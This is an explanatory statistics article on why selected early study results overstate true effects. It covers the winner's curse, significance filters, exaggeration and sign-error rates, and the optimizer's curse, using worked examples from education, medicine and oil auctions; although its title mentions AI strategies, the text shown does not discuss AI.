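# Why early studies of interventions overstate their benefits, and how similar selection affects arguments for AI strategies

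## What an early study measures and why its result may not last

The first studies of a medical treatment, a teaching programme or a public policy tend to give larger estimates of its benefit than later studies do. Later studies sometimes find no benefit, and occasionally they find harm. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis gathered examples from clinical trials, genetics, ecology and psychology in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (2008). Much of the difference is due to selection. People notice, publish and act on early results partly because those results are large. Selection can also lead to overestimates when someone picks the best-looking option from a set of uncertain estimates, as when choosing among strategies for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer.

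### What a trial estimates

Suppose a school authority wants to know whether tutoring raises reading scores. Researchers randomly assign half the pupils to tutoring and half to their usual lessons, test everyone at the end of the year and compare the average scores. The difference between the averages reflects both the true effect of the tutoring and chance, because random assignment will have put a few more strong readers in one group than in the other.

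Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, defines the true effect as the difference researchers would see between two perfectly matched groups, or in an infinitely large trial. He adds that random allocation may leave the groups quite unbalanced in any single trial, although some textbooks misdescribe it as a way of balancing them. Random allocation guarantees that any imbalance is due to chance, so the overestimates and underestimates would average out over many repeats of the trial. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

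An **effect size** is how much an intervention changes an outcome. If a new bus lane cuts a 40-minute commute to 34 minutes, its effect size is 6 minutes, or 0.85 as a ratio of the new time to the old. To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual values vary. If journey times have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the bus lane's effect is half a standard deviation. Medical researchers often prefer the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

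The **standard error** is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true effect due to chance alone. If a commuter times four mornings before the bus lane opens and four mornings after, her estimate of the time saved has a standard error of about eight and a half minutes, which is more than the saving she is trying to measure. If she timed a hundred mornings of each, the standard error would be less than two minutes.

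Researchers conventionally call a result **statistically significant** if, with no true effect, chance would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. In most trials, this means an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For example, 61 heads in 100 tosses would be statistically significant evidence that a coin is loaded, because a fair coin lands at least that far from an even split only about 3.5% of the time, but 60 heads would not be. According to *The Truth Wears Off* (Lehrer, 2010), the statistician Ronald Fisher chose 5% somewhat arbitrarily, because it made pencil and slide-rule calculations easier.

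**Statistical power** is the probability that a study of a given size gives a significant result when the effect has its true size. If the friend's coin really lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will give a significant result a little under half the time, and 20 tosses only about one time in eight. Many clinical trials have power about as low as the 20-toss test. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* (2024) cites an estimate that nine in ten clinical trials have less than 80% power and that the median is 13%. With 20 tosses, a significant result towards heads also requires at least 15 heads, or 75%, so any such result makes the coin look far more loaded than it is.

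In a **replication**, researchers repeat a study with new participants to find out whether the intervention contributed to the original result. In a **meta-analysis**, they pool the estimates from several studies and give the more precise ones more weight, so a study of 2,000 people usually counts for more than a study of 12. Pooling reduces chance error, but it does not correct for studies that never reached the analyst.

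### How an unbiased estimate misleads

Even if each trial is unbiased, the estimate from a trial that somebody has picked out for its result is not the best guess at the true effect. Simpson shows why with a simulation of many trials of different interventions. The true effects centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and every trial has a standard error of 0.25.

Trials of interventions whose true effect is 0.6 give an average estimate of 0.6. But policymakers don't know the true effect and have to infer it from the estimate. Among trials with an estimate of 0.6, the average true effect is 0.48, so the estimate is 25% too high on average.

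Trials that find large effects tend to overstate them because large true effects are rarer than moderate ones. A trial can measure an effect of 0.6 because the true effect is 0.4 and chance added 0.2, or because the true effect is 0.8 and chance subtracted 0.2. The two errors are equally likely, but in Simpson's collection, effects near 0.4 are more than two and a half times as common as effects near 0.8. Most of the trials that measure 0.6 therefore overestimate the true effect.

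So if people focus on a study because of its result, that result is a biased guide to the true effect, even if the study itself was unbiased and nobody did anything wrong. The overestimate appears in Simpson's simulation even though every trial in it is properly randomised and every result is available. He chose his real data with this in mind, using 106 trials for the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that puts all its evaluation reports on a public website.

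This overestimation is called the **winner's curse**, and it doesn't affect every estimate. In Simpson's set-up, the same reasoning implies that estimates below the average are too low. Ioannidis argues that newly discovered effects are inflated only when results must pass a threshold and the study has too little power to pass it reliably. He notes that when power is ample, first estimates can even be slightly too small, for instance when a large trial misses the threshold at every interim analysis and passes it only at the end.

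### From oil leases to research findings

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid on at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and the bill strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked there as a research geophysicist, told the story to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Management asked the research department for a remedy. Before the next sale, the geologists, geophysicists and researchers each cut their figures without knowing the others had done the same, and the company bought nothing. Capen and his colleagues Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell then built a simulation of the bidding, and in 1971 they published the paper that introduced the term.

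*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out the reasoning. Suppose that a tract is worth the same to every company, and that the companies' experts estimate its value correctly on average, though some estimates are far too high and others far too low. The companies with high estimates bid the most, so the winner tends to be a company that overestimated. The more rivals there are, the larger the winner's overestimate tends to be. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company that wins against 50 others should feel "ill".

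A classroom experiment that Thaler describes shows how strong this effect can be. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess at the value was $5.13. The average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners overpaid on average even though the group had guessed too low.

Whether oil companies lost money is less settled. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. He also reports another analysis of the same sales, with a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, that found profits, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. This dispute matters little for research findings, because the estimates behind winning bids tend to be too high even when bidders who understand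 the curse bid low enough to avoid a loss (Capen's rule was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty). *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) derived that result from a mathematical model under more general conditions than the three engineers had considered. Thaler therefore distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who earns less than expected. The second case applies most directly to treatments, since a drug may work but less well than its trial suggested.

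Geneticists met the same problem when they began to scan the genome for variants linked to disease, because they keep only the few variants that pass a very strict threshold. *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* credits Göring and colleagues with formally raising the issue and arguing that only an independent sample can give reliable estimates. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* reports a later test using UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic records. Researchers split the data at random into three equal parts, 100 times over, and used the first part as the discovery study, looking for variants linked to body mass index. In the rounds where a variant passed the threshold, its estimated association was up to five times its average over all the rounds. Every round drew on the same pool of people and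 the same measurements, so a change in the effect or in the methods cannot explain the gap.

In medicine, *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares journals to an auction in which the most spectacular results win the space. It notes that an oil company that overbids bears the loss itself, whereas a journal that prints an exaggerated result may suffer little, and the harm falls on doctors, patients, funders and other scientists. Economists have since made a similar argument about social programmes, where officials choose which ones to expand based on early trials.

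### Winner's curse, decline effect and reversal

Psychologists have also seen results shrink with further testing. In the early 1930s Joseph Banks Rhine of Duke University tested people for extrasensory perception with cards each marked with one of five symbols, so about 20% of guesses should be right by chance. Lehrer recounts that one student, Adam Linzmayer, averaged nearly 50% in his first sessions but fell to barely above chance over several thousand later guesses. Rhine called this trend the "decline effect". The psychologist Jonathan Schooler revived the term after his own best-known finding began to shrink. He had reported in 1990 that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. His first attempt to repeat the study, in 1995, gave an effect 30% smaller, and the next year the effect shrank by another 30%.

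The **decline effect** is the observation that reported effect sizes fall as studies of the same question accumulate. Schooler (2014) called a large replication of his face study a "win–win situation", since a success would support his original finding and a failure would support the decline effect. But calling a failure an example of the decline effect would not explain why it happened.

Protzko and Schooler (2017), in *Decline Effects*, sort the possible causes of a shrinking effect by what was true when the first study took place. There may have been no effect. In 1993, students who had listened to a Mozart sonata did better on a spatial task, but many replications failed and the effect now looks like a fluke. Or the effect may have been real and the first estimates too high. Or the first estimate may have been right, but only under conditions that nobody had written down. In one set of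 online experiments, people gave more money to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. The finding disappeared among participants who had played many such games and returned when the researchers recruited newcomers. Finally, the world may have changed. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, for example, white American students became less willing to endorse negative stereotypes of African Americans.

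The winner's curse can cause a decline in the first two situations but not in the last two. It can also inflate an estimate without anyone seeing a decline, because the decline appears only when somebody repeats the study.

Schooler doubts that luck explains most declines. He told Lehrer that many of the results that later shrank had looked too solid to be luck, with odds of around a million to one against chance. This is reasonable as a point about chance error, since the variants with the strongest evidence in the UK Biobank test had estimates inflated by less than 25%. But those odds account only for chance, not for a flawed procedure or for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the most striking one.

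A **reversal** occurs when a later and better study finds that an intervention thought to be beneficial is harmful. If a first trial suggests that a drug cuts deaths by 30%, a larger trial that finds a 5% cut shrinks the estimate, while one that finds a 10% increase in deaths reverses it. Correcting an overestimate only brings it back to the true effect, so it produces a reversal only when the intervention is in fact harmful.

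How often an estimate has the wrong sign depends heavily on the noise. Among the trials in Simpson's simulation with an estimate of +0.6, about 1.5% tested an intervention that did harm. Doubling the standard error would raise that share to about 20%. Both figures depend on his assumption that half of all interventions are harmful, which is pessimistic for most fields. Early studies without random allocation can also get the sign wrong because of who receives the treatment, for example when healthier patients choose to take the drug.

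Young and colleagues use the term "Proteus phenomenon" for an extreme first result followed by an extreme result in the opposite direction. This sequence is easy to mistake for a reversal, but the second study may be as small as the first, and may also have been published because its result was striking. Unless the second study is also better, the direction of the effect remains unknown.

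## How a significance threshold inflates estimates

People most often select studies for their results by checking whether those results are statistically significant. Journals do this when they prefer significant results, and *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) points out that authors and readers do it too when they concentrate on promising findings. This filter is simple enough that statisticians can calculate how much it inflates the estimates that pass. The inflation depends on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error.

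### The model

In the tutoring trial, b is the estimated gain in reading scores, β is the true gain and s is the standard error. In the model, b follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on β with a standard deviation of s, so about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96s of β. A result is significant if b is more than 1.96s from zero.

The ratio β/s is the **signal-to-noise ratio**, and it determines the power of the trial:

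power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − β/s) + Φ(−1.96 − β/s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If β is positive, a significant result in the right direction has probability 1 − Φ(1.96 − β/s), and one in the wrong direction has probability Φ(−1.96 − β/s).

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommended that researchers also calculate how misleading a significant result is likely to be. The **exaggeration ratio** (or type M error, for magnitude) is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect:

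exaggeration ratio = E(|b| given |b| > 1.96s) / |β|

E stands for the average over many repeats of the trial, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. The **sign-error rate** (or type S error) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For a positive β it is:

sign-error rate = Φ(−1.96 − β/s) / power

Gelman and Carlin found the exaggeration ratio by simulation. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derived an exact expression, and one also follows from van Zwet and Cator's proofs. If θ stands for β/s and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x, then:

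exaggeration ratio = 1 + [φ(1.96 − θ) + φ(1.96 + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(1.96 + θ))] / (θ × power)

Van Zwet and Cator proved that this ratio always falls as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Earlier writers had shown this only by simulation.

### A tutoring trial with 225 pupils, and one with 3,600

Suppose that tutoring really raises reading scores by 2 points and that the trial has a standard error of 2 points. An estimated gain is significant only if it exceeds 3.92 points, so no trial of this size can give a result that is both accurate and significant. Chance has to add at least 1.92 points to the true gain, which happens about 17% of the time. The significant gains average about 5 points, roughly 2.5 times the true gain.

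If the standard error is only a quarter as large, at 0.5 points, the significance threshold drops to 0.98 points, well below the true gain. Only the lowest 2% of estimates then miss the threshold, and the rest average 2.03 points, so the inflation almost vanishes.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pupils, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many pupils. If reading scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the two groups are equal in size, the first trial needs about 225 pupils and the second needs 3,600. The table gives the model's results for four sizes of trial, all with a true gain of 2 points.

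| Pupils | Standard error | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Sign-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 points | 8% | 9.6 points | 4.8 | 9% |
| 225 | 2 points | 17% | 5.0 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 900 | 1 point | 52% | 2.8 points | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 3,600 | 0.5 points | 98% | 2.03 points | 1.01 | practically zero |

Small samples therefore matter a great deal in early studies. The 56-pupil trial is as unbiased as the 3,600-pupil trial, but its estimate has to be much further from the truth to reach significance. Gelman and Carlin argue that when a small study gets a significant result despite the long odds against it, its estimate is almost certainly too large. They say some researchers mistakenly find such a result especially impressive because of those odds.

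Samples that many psychologists would consider respectable can still be too small. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives the example of comparing two groups of 48 people when the true effect is 0.35 standard deviations, a reasonable guess for an average effect in psychology. Such a study has 40% power, and significant results overstate the effect by 58% on average.

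Reporting a margin of error doesn't solve the problem. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and it contains the true effect in 95% of all repeats of a trial. Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is below about 50%, fewer than 95% of the intervals from significant results contain the true effect. For the 225-pupil trial, the figure is 84%.

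### Power in real trials

How much this matters in practice depends on how much power real studies have. Nobody can look this up, because power depends on the true effect. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, found a way to estimate it for a large collection of trials at once. They took the main result of 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the leading collection of reviews of medical evidence. (The 2020 preprint used 23,747.)

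For each trial they divided the estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. In the model, a z-value is the trial's signal-to-noise ratio plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise therefore makes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the z-values 1 greater than that of the true signal-to-noise ratios. To remove this extra spread, the researchers described the z-values as a blend of four bell curves, all centred on zero, and subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve. The standard deviation of the narrowest curve, for example, fell from 1.17 to 0.61. From the resulting curves they could tell how common large and small signal-to-noise ratios are in the whole collection, but not which trials had large true effects.

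The median signal-to-noise ratio was 0.83, which gives the median power of 13% noted earlier. A trial with 13% power that reaches significance overstates the true effect by a factor of about 3 on average (2.9 in the preprint).

But the typical significant result in medicine overstates the true effect by less than a factor of three, because trials with 13% power rarely produce significant results and trials with high power usually do. Average power is 28%, so the half of trials with the least power supply less than a quarter of the significant results. A significant result is therefore some evidence that the trial had more power than most. Taking this into account, van Zwet and colleagues found that an estimate that only just reaches significance overstates the true effect by a median factor of about 1.7.

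Across all significant results, the typical overestimate is smaller still. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) sorted the same trials by p-value, the probability that must be below 0.05 for a result to count as significant. The median overestimate was 29% among all significant results and 56% among those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In the latter group, a quarter of the estimates were at least 2.8 times the true effect, and an identical repeat of a trial would have only a 37% chance of giving a significant result in the same direction. Low power is therefore enough to explain many failed replications in medicine.

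These figures are probably too optimistic. Cochrane's reviewers look for unpublished trials, but they are unlikely to find them all, and the ones they miss tend to have unimpressive results. Van Zwet and colleagues note that true power is therefore likely to be even lower and the exaggeration greater.

### Why trials have less power than planned

Most clinical trials aim for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect of a particular size, which the planners have to choose before they know the true one. They usually choose the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, or the benefit they hope for. A median power of 13% therefore need not mean that incompetence is widespread.

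Under the normal model, a trial has 80% power if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. Suppose that a company designs a trial with 80% power to detect a 10-point fall in blood pressure, but the drug really lowers it by 3 points. The true effect is then 0.84 standard errors, and the power is 13%. Van Zwet and colleagues think that most of the gap arises because treatments are less effective than hoped, although trials also lose power when they recruit too few patients or when patients vary more than expected.

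Some of the optimism is avoidable. Gelman and Carlin observe that researchers who must show adequate power before starting a study have a strong motive to assume a large effect. Many also take the assumed effect from an earlier small study, whose estimate is likely to be inflated. A school authority that believed the 5-point gain from the 225-pupil trial would calculate that a follow-up needs about 280 pupils for 80% power. If the true gain were 2 points, a follow-up of that size would have about 20% power, and reaching 80% would take roughly 1,760 pupils.

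Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes the same sequence in medicine. A first trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of an event by 35%, and the researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The real reduction is 8%, so the second trial finds nothing significant and people say the first result failed to replicate. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, warns that researchers who rely on published overestimates may believe they have 80% power when they have about 6%.

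### Sign errors

At 6% power, a significant result can be misleading about both the size and the direction of an effect. Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey from the 2012 American presidential election, which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. The difference was significant, with a standard error of 8.1 points. But support for Barack Obama moved by only 7 points during the whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the survey had 6% power. Significant results from such a survey would exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

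A large sample doesn't prevent this if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin also examined a study of 2,972 people that reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, significant results would exaggerate its size 25-fold on average, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign.

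Sign errors are rare in better-powered studies because an estimate has to miss the true effect by much more to be significant in the wrong direction than in the right one. In the 225-pupil tutoring trial, an estimate is significant in the right direction if it lands at least 0.96 standard errors above the true gain, which happens in about 17% of trials. To be significant in the wrong direction, it has to fall at least 2.96 standard errors below the true gain, past zero to the opposite threshold, which happens in about 0.15%. A larger signal-to-noise ratio widens the gap between these distances and makes sign errors rarer still, because the far tail of a bell curve thins out very quickly. Sign errors become a concern below about 10% power, according to Gelman and Carlin, and *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) puts the level above which the risk is negligible at about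 30%.

For the Cochrane trials, van Zwet and colleagues estimate that 2% of significant results have the wrong sign, as do 5% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. So a significance threshold often exaggerates a medical treatment's benefit but seldom makes a harmful treatment look beneficial. Reversals in medicine are more likely to have other causes, such as a lack of random allocation.

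### What the argument depends on

In the tutoring example, selection causes all the inflation in the average. The significant 17% of estimates average about 5 points, the other 83% average about 1.4 points, and all the estimates together average exactly 2. Someone who sees every result and weights each appropriately is not misled. Gelman and Carlin suspect that the significance filter plays a large part in the declines that Lehrer described, but it can do so only where people treat significant first results differently from the rest.

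Estimates can be inflated even without a significance threshold, however, as the oil auctions showed. In the Cochrane data, nonsignificant estimates with p-values between 0.1 and 0.5 were too large by a median of 67%. This happens because small true effects are more common than large ones, as Simpson's simulation illustrated. Estimates tended to be too small only when p-values were above about 0.6. Abolishing the 5% rule would therefore not make it safe to take individual estimates at face value.

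A stricter significance threshold can increase the exaggeration. Some researchers have proposed lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.5% so that fewer false findings pass. In the 225-pupil trial, this would raise the estimate needed for significance from 3.92 to 5.61 points and cut power to under 4%. The average significant estimate would rise from 5 to 6.4 points. Van Zwet and Cator proved that a stricter threshold increases the exaggeration in any given study.

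In the Cochrane data, however, the results with p-values below 0.001 were the least exaggerated, with a median overestimate of only 16%. This is because a strict threshold also changes which studies pass. In a mixed collection, the results that pass come mostly from trials with large true effects or large samples, whose estimates are only slightly exaggerated. A stricter rule should therefore help a reader who is choosing among many trials of varying quality. It harms the reader of a field in which all the studies are small, unless researchers respond by running larger ones.

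The Cochrane figures also depend on treating unrelated trials as comparable. To apply the factor of 1.7 to a new heart drug, a doctor has to assume that its trial is like a random draw from a database that also covers physiotherapy and antidepressants. Van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that the database is not a random sample of all trials, and that readers always know something that sets a trial apart, such as the disease, the design or the sponsor. They offer their figures as a starting point for someone who sets that knowledge aside. This seems reasonable for a first trial of a new kind of treatment, when there is little other evidence, but much less so when a dozen similar drugs have already been tested in large trials. The assumption that trials are comparable affects only the estimates of how much power they have, because the relationship between power and exaggeration follows from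 the normal model.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects to a broader habit of distrusting low-powered tests. In *How not to turn power on its head* (2026), on her blog Error Statistics, she calls it a mistake to suppose that a test gives poor evidence of effects it had low power to detect. The logic is that if a test would rarely give a significant result when the effect is small, then a significant result is a reason to think the effect is larger than that. For instance, if tutoring raised scores by only 1 point, the 225-pupil trial would give an estimate of 5 or more only about 2% of the time.

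That is a fair point about whether tutoring works, but it doesn't make 5 points a good estimate of the gain. Whether it is one depends, as in Simpson's simulation, on how common gains of that size are among tutoring programmes. The blog post *Understanding p-values* (2024) describes the two approaches as different kinds of averaging and considers both valid. One averages over what would happen if the effect were zero, and the other over an estimated range of true effects. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for tutoring, but its reliability depends on the quality of the information about other programmes.

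Other critics accept that selection inflates estimates but dislike Gelman and Carlin's measures. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of sign errors incoherent and argues that their rates duplicate error rates that statisticians already use. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, he and his colleagues recommend instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. For the 225-pupil trial this is 3.92 points, so anyone who doubts that tutoring can raise scores by that much can see that a significant estimate from the trial would be too high. Gelman replied on Lakens's blog that he developed the measures to help people understand selection on significance, and that he rarely needs them in his own work because he rarely selects results that way.

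## Choosing the most promising of many candidates

A school authority that can afford only one programme may compare ten trials and pick the programme with the largest estimated gain, whether or not that gain is statistically significant. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen programme tends to deliver less than its trial suggested, even if every trial is unbiased and the authority sees all the results. This effect, the **optimizer's curse**, is the winner's curse as it occurs in decisions.

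Smith and Winkler work in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option open to a company or government and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the resulting disappointments may help to explain why decision makers are sceptical of such recommendations. Another group reached a similar analysis a year later. One of them reports in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that their paper has had only three citations in about 20 years, and blames its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

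Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a standard error of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

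The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is correct on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. The option that the authority picks has the highest estimate but can't be better than the best option, so its estimate is too high on average, unless the best option is certain to get the highest estimate. This argument requires unbiased estimates, but not a bell curve, equal standard errors or independent errors.

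Calculating the size of the overestimate does require a model. Suppose someone draws N numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let e(N) be the average value of the highest. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It keeps rising because each new draw might beat all the others, but slowly because very high draws are rare. If all the options have the same true value and every estimate has a standard error of s, the highest of N estimates is too high by e(N) × s on average.

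### Ten reading programmes

Real options usually differ in value, so the highest estimate reflects both merit and luck. Suppose the authority is choosing among ten reading programmes whose true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each programme has had one trial with a standard error of 2 points, like the 225-pupil tutoring trial.

Chance error adds to the spread of the estimates, so their variance is 1 + 4 = 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24 points. The highest of the ten estimates therefore averages 2 + 1.54 × 2.24, or about 5.4 points.

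Only one-fifth of that variance comes from real differences between programmes, so on average only one-fifth of an estimate's distance from the mean is real. The winner's estimate is about 3.4 points above the mean, so its true gain is about 0.7 points above the mean, or 2.7 points, which is about half the gain the authority expected.

If m is the mean true effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error, the general formulas are:

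winner's average estimate = m + e(N) × √(τ² + s²)

winner's average true effect = m + e(N) × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

The table shows what happens when the number of programmes or the standard error changes.

| Programmes | Standard error | Winner's estimate | Winner's true gain | Best programme's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 points | 3.9 points | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 2 points | 5.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
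| 100 | 2 points | 7.6 points | 3.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 8.3 points | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

Testing 100 programmes instead of ten raises the winner's estimated gain by about 2.2 points but its true gain by only 0.4, so most of the apparent improvement is luck. Noisier tests raise the winner's estimated gain but lower its true gain. With a standard error of 4 points, the winner appears to raise scores by 8.3 points, but its true gain is barely larger than that of a programme picked at random.

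These figures apply if the errors in the ten trials are independent. If all ten trials used the same reading test, and that test overstated reading gains, the error would raise every estimate equally and not affect which programme won. If half of the error variance were shared by all ten trials, selection would inflate the winner's estimate by about 1.8 points instead of 2.75.

### How a wrong estimate can lead to the right choice

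Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopt the one that does best. They separate three quantities that a company might care about:

- The **selective winner's curse** is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. For the ten reading programmes, it averages 5.44 − 2.69 = 2.75 points.
- The **global winner's curse** is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The best programme's true gain averages 3.54 points, so the global curse averages 1.90 points.
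- **Regret** is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the winner, or what the company loses by picking the wrong one. Here it averages 0.85 points.

A simple identity connects them:

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

It holds in every experiment, because the winner's estimate appears in both curses and cancels out.

The global and selective winner's curses are easy to confuse. Smith and Winkler's original paper included a simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options were one standard error apart, the paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard errors. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected this to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation model. The normal model gives 0.22 for the global winner's curse and 0.54 for the selective one, so the simulation had probably compared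 the winner's estimate with the best option's true value instead of the winner's. The difference of 0.32 is the regret, which arose because the best option won only 73% of the time. When neighbouring options were three standard errors apart, the best one won 98% of the time and the disappointment almost vanished.

Regret depends only on which option is chosen. If the school authority lowered its forecast for the winning programme from 5.4 to 2.7 points, the forecast would be right on average, but pupils would get the same programme. The winner is still the best choice, because programmes with higher estimates have higher true gains on average. Its expected gain is 2.7 points, compared with 2 for a programme picked at random.

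With two options, Berman and colleagues give a formula for the average regret:

average regret = d × Φ(−d/S)

Here d is the true difference between the options and S is the standard error of the estimated difference. Picking the wrong option does little harm when d is small and rarely happens when d is large, so the average regret is never more than about 0.17 × S. For two reading programmes with standard errors of 2 points each, that is at most half a point.

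A method that gives a less biased estimate can lead to a worse choice. For example, the authority could use half the pupils in each trial to pick a winner and the other half to estimate its gain. That would remove the selective winner's curse, but the choice would rest on half as much data. If the true gains of two programmes differed by 2 points, the chance of picking the worse one would rise from 24% to 31%. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, picking the highest average was the best policy for minimising regret, including in one calibrated to data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform.

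Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, found a similar conflict in designing experiments. Researchers need to test two treatments on fairly equal numbers of people to choose reliably between them, but they should put more people on the treatment that looks better if they want to measure the winner's effect precisely.

The size of the estimate does matter if the authority also has to decide whether to buy any programme at all. Suppose a programme is worth its cost only if it raises scores by at least 3 points. Buying the winner would be a mistake on average, even though its estimate of 5.4 points is well above that threshold. A company faces the same problem when it considers replacing a well-tested web page. Most new versions will be no better than the old one, and even a real improvement has to be large enough to cover the cost of switching.

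### When some estimates are noisier than others

Picking the highest estimate can also be a mistake when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one reading programme has an estimated gain of 5 points with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimated gain of 7 points with a standard error of 3. If true gains vary as before, on average half of the first programme's distance from the mean is real, which gives an expected gain of 3.5 points. Only a tenth of the second programme's distance is real on average, which gives 2.5 points, so the first programme is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

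Noisier candidates are also more likely to produce extreme estimates. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. Half had solid evidence and half were speculative, with errors four times as large. The speculative charities were no better on average and their true effects varied no more, yet one of them topped the ranking 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Giving to the highest-ranked charity with solid evidence saved nearly twice as many lives as giving to the top charity overall.

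This result depends on the assumption that the true effects of both kinds of charity vary equally. As titotal notes, the right discount depends on the size of the errors compared with the spread of the true effects. If the speculative charities' true effects were also four times as spread out, their estimates would need no extra discount. Some speculative projects may well have unusually large benefits, so noise alone isn't a reason to reject them. The evaluator needs evidence of how widely their true effects vary, which is hard to get because only the estimates are visible.

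Choosing well is harder still if nobody knows which estimates are noisy. Denrell and Liu (2012) examined this problem for people and organisations in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In some settings early success leads to more success, so a lucky start can outweigh ability. *A normative theory of luck* explains that the most successful people in Denrell and Liu's model tend to come from these settings, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit.

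Studies of programmes can follow the same pattern. Above a certain point, programmes with higher estimated gains can deliver less on average. Suppose that half of the trials of reading programmes have a standard error of 0.5 points and half have a standard error of 3 points, but the authority sees only the estimates. Programmes with an estimated gain of 4 points will deliver about 2.8 on average, while those with an estimated gain of 6 points will deliver only about 2.4. An estimate of 6 almost certainly comes from a noisy trial, since a precise trial would hardly ever give one that high, whereas an estimate of 4 could easily have come from either kind.

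More rounds of selection don't necessarily solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, describe a model in which performance in each period is skill plus noise. As selection continues in the model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall.

Such reversals seem to occur in real education trials. Simpson applied van Zwet and colleagues' method to the main results of the 106 Education Endowment Foundation trials. Butterfly Phonics, a reading programme, had an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and the Graduate Coaching Program had 0.36. But the Butterfly Phonics estimate was less precise, so its expected true effect after adjustment was only 0.19, compared with 0.30 for the coaching programme.

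The adjustments are this large because most of the programmes seem to have had very small effects. Based on the effects that the researchers aimed to detect, the trials had a median power of 83%, but Simpson's model puts it at 6%. He concludes that an estimate that only just reached significance should be divided by about 2.5, and that about 14% of the 20 significant results probably have the wrong sign.

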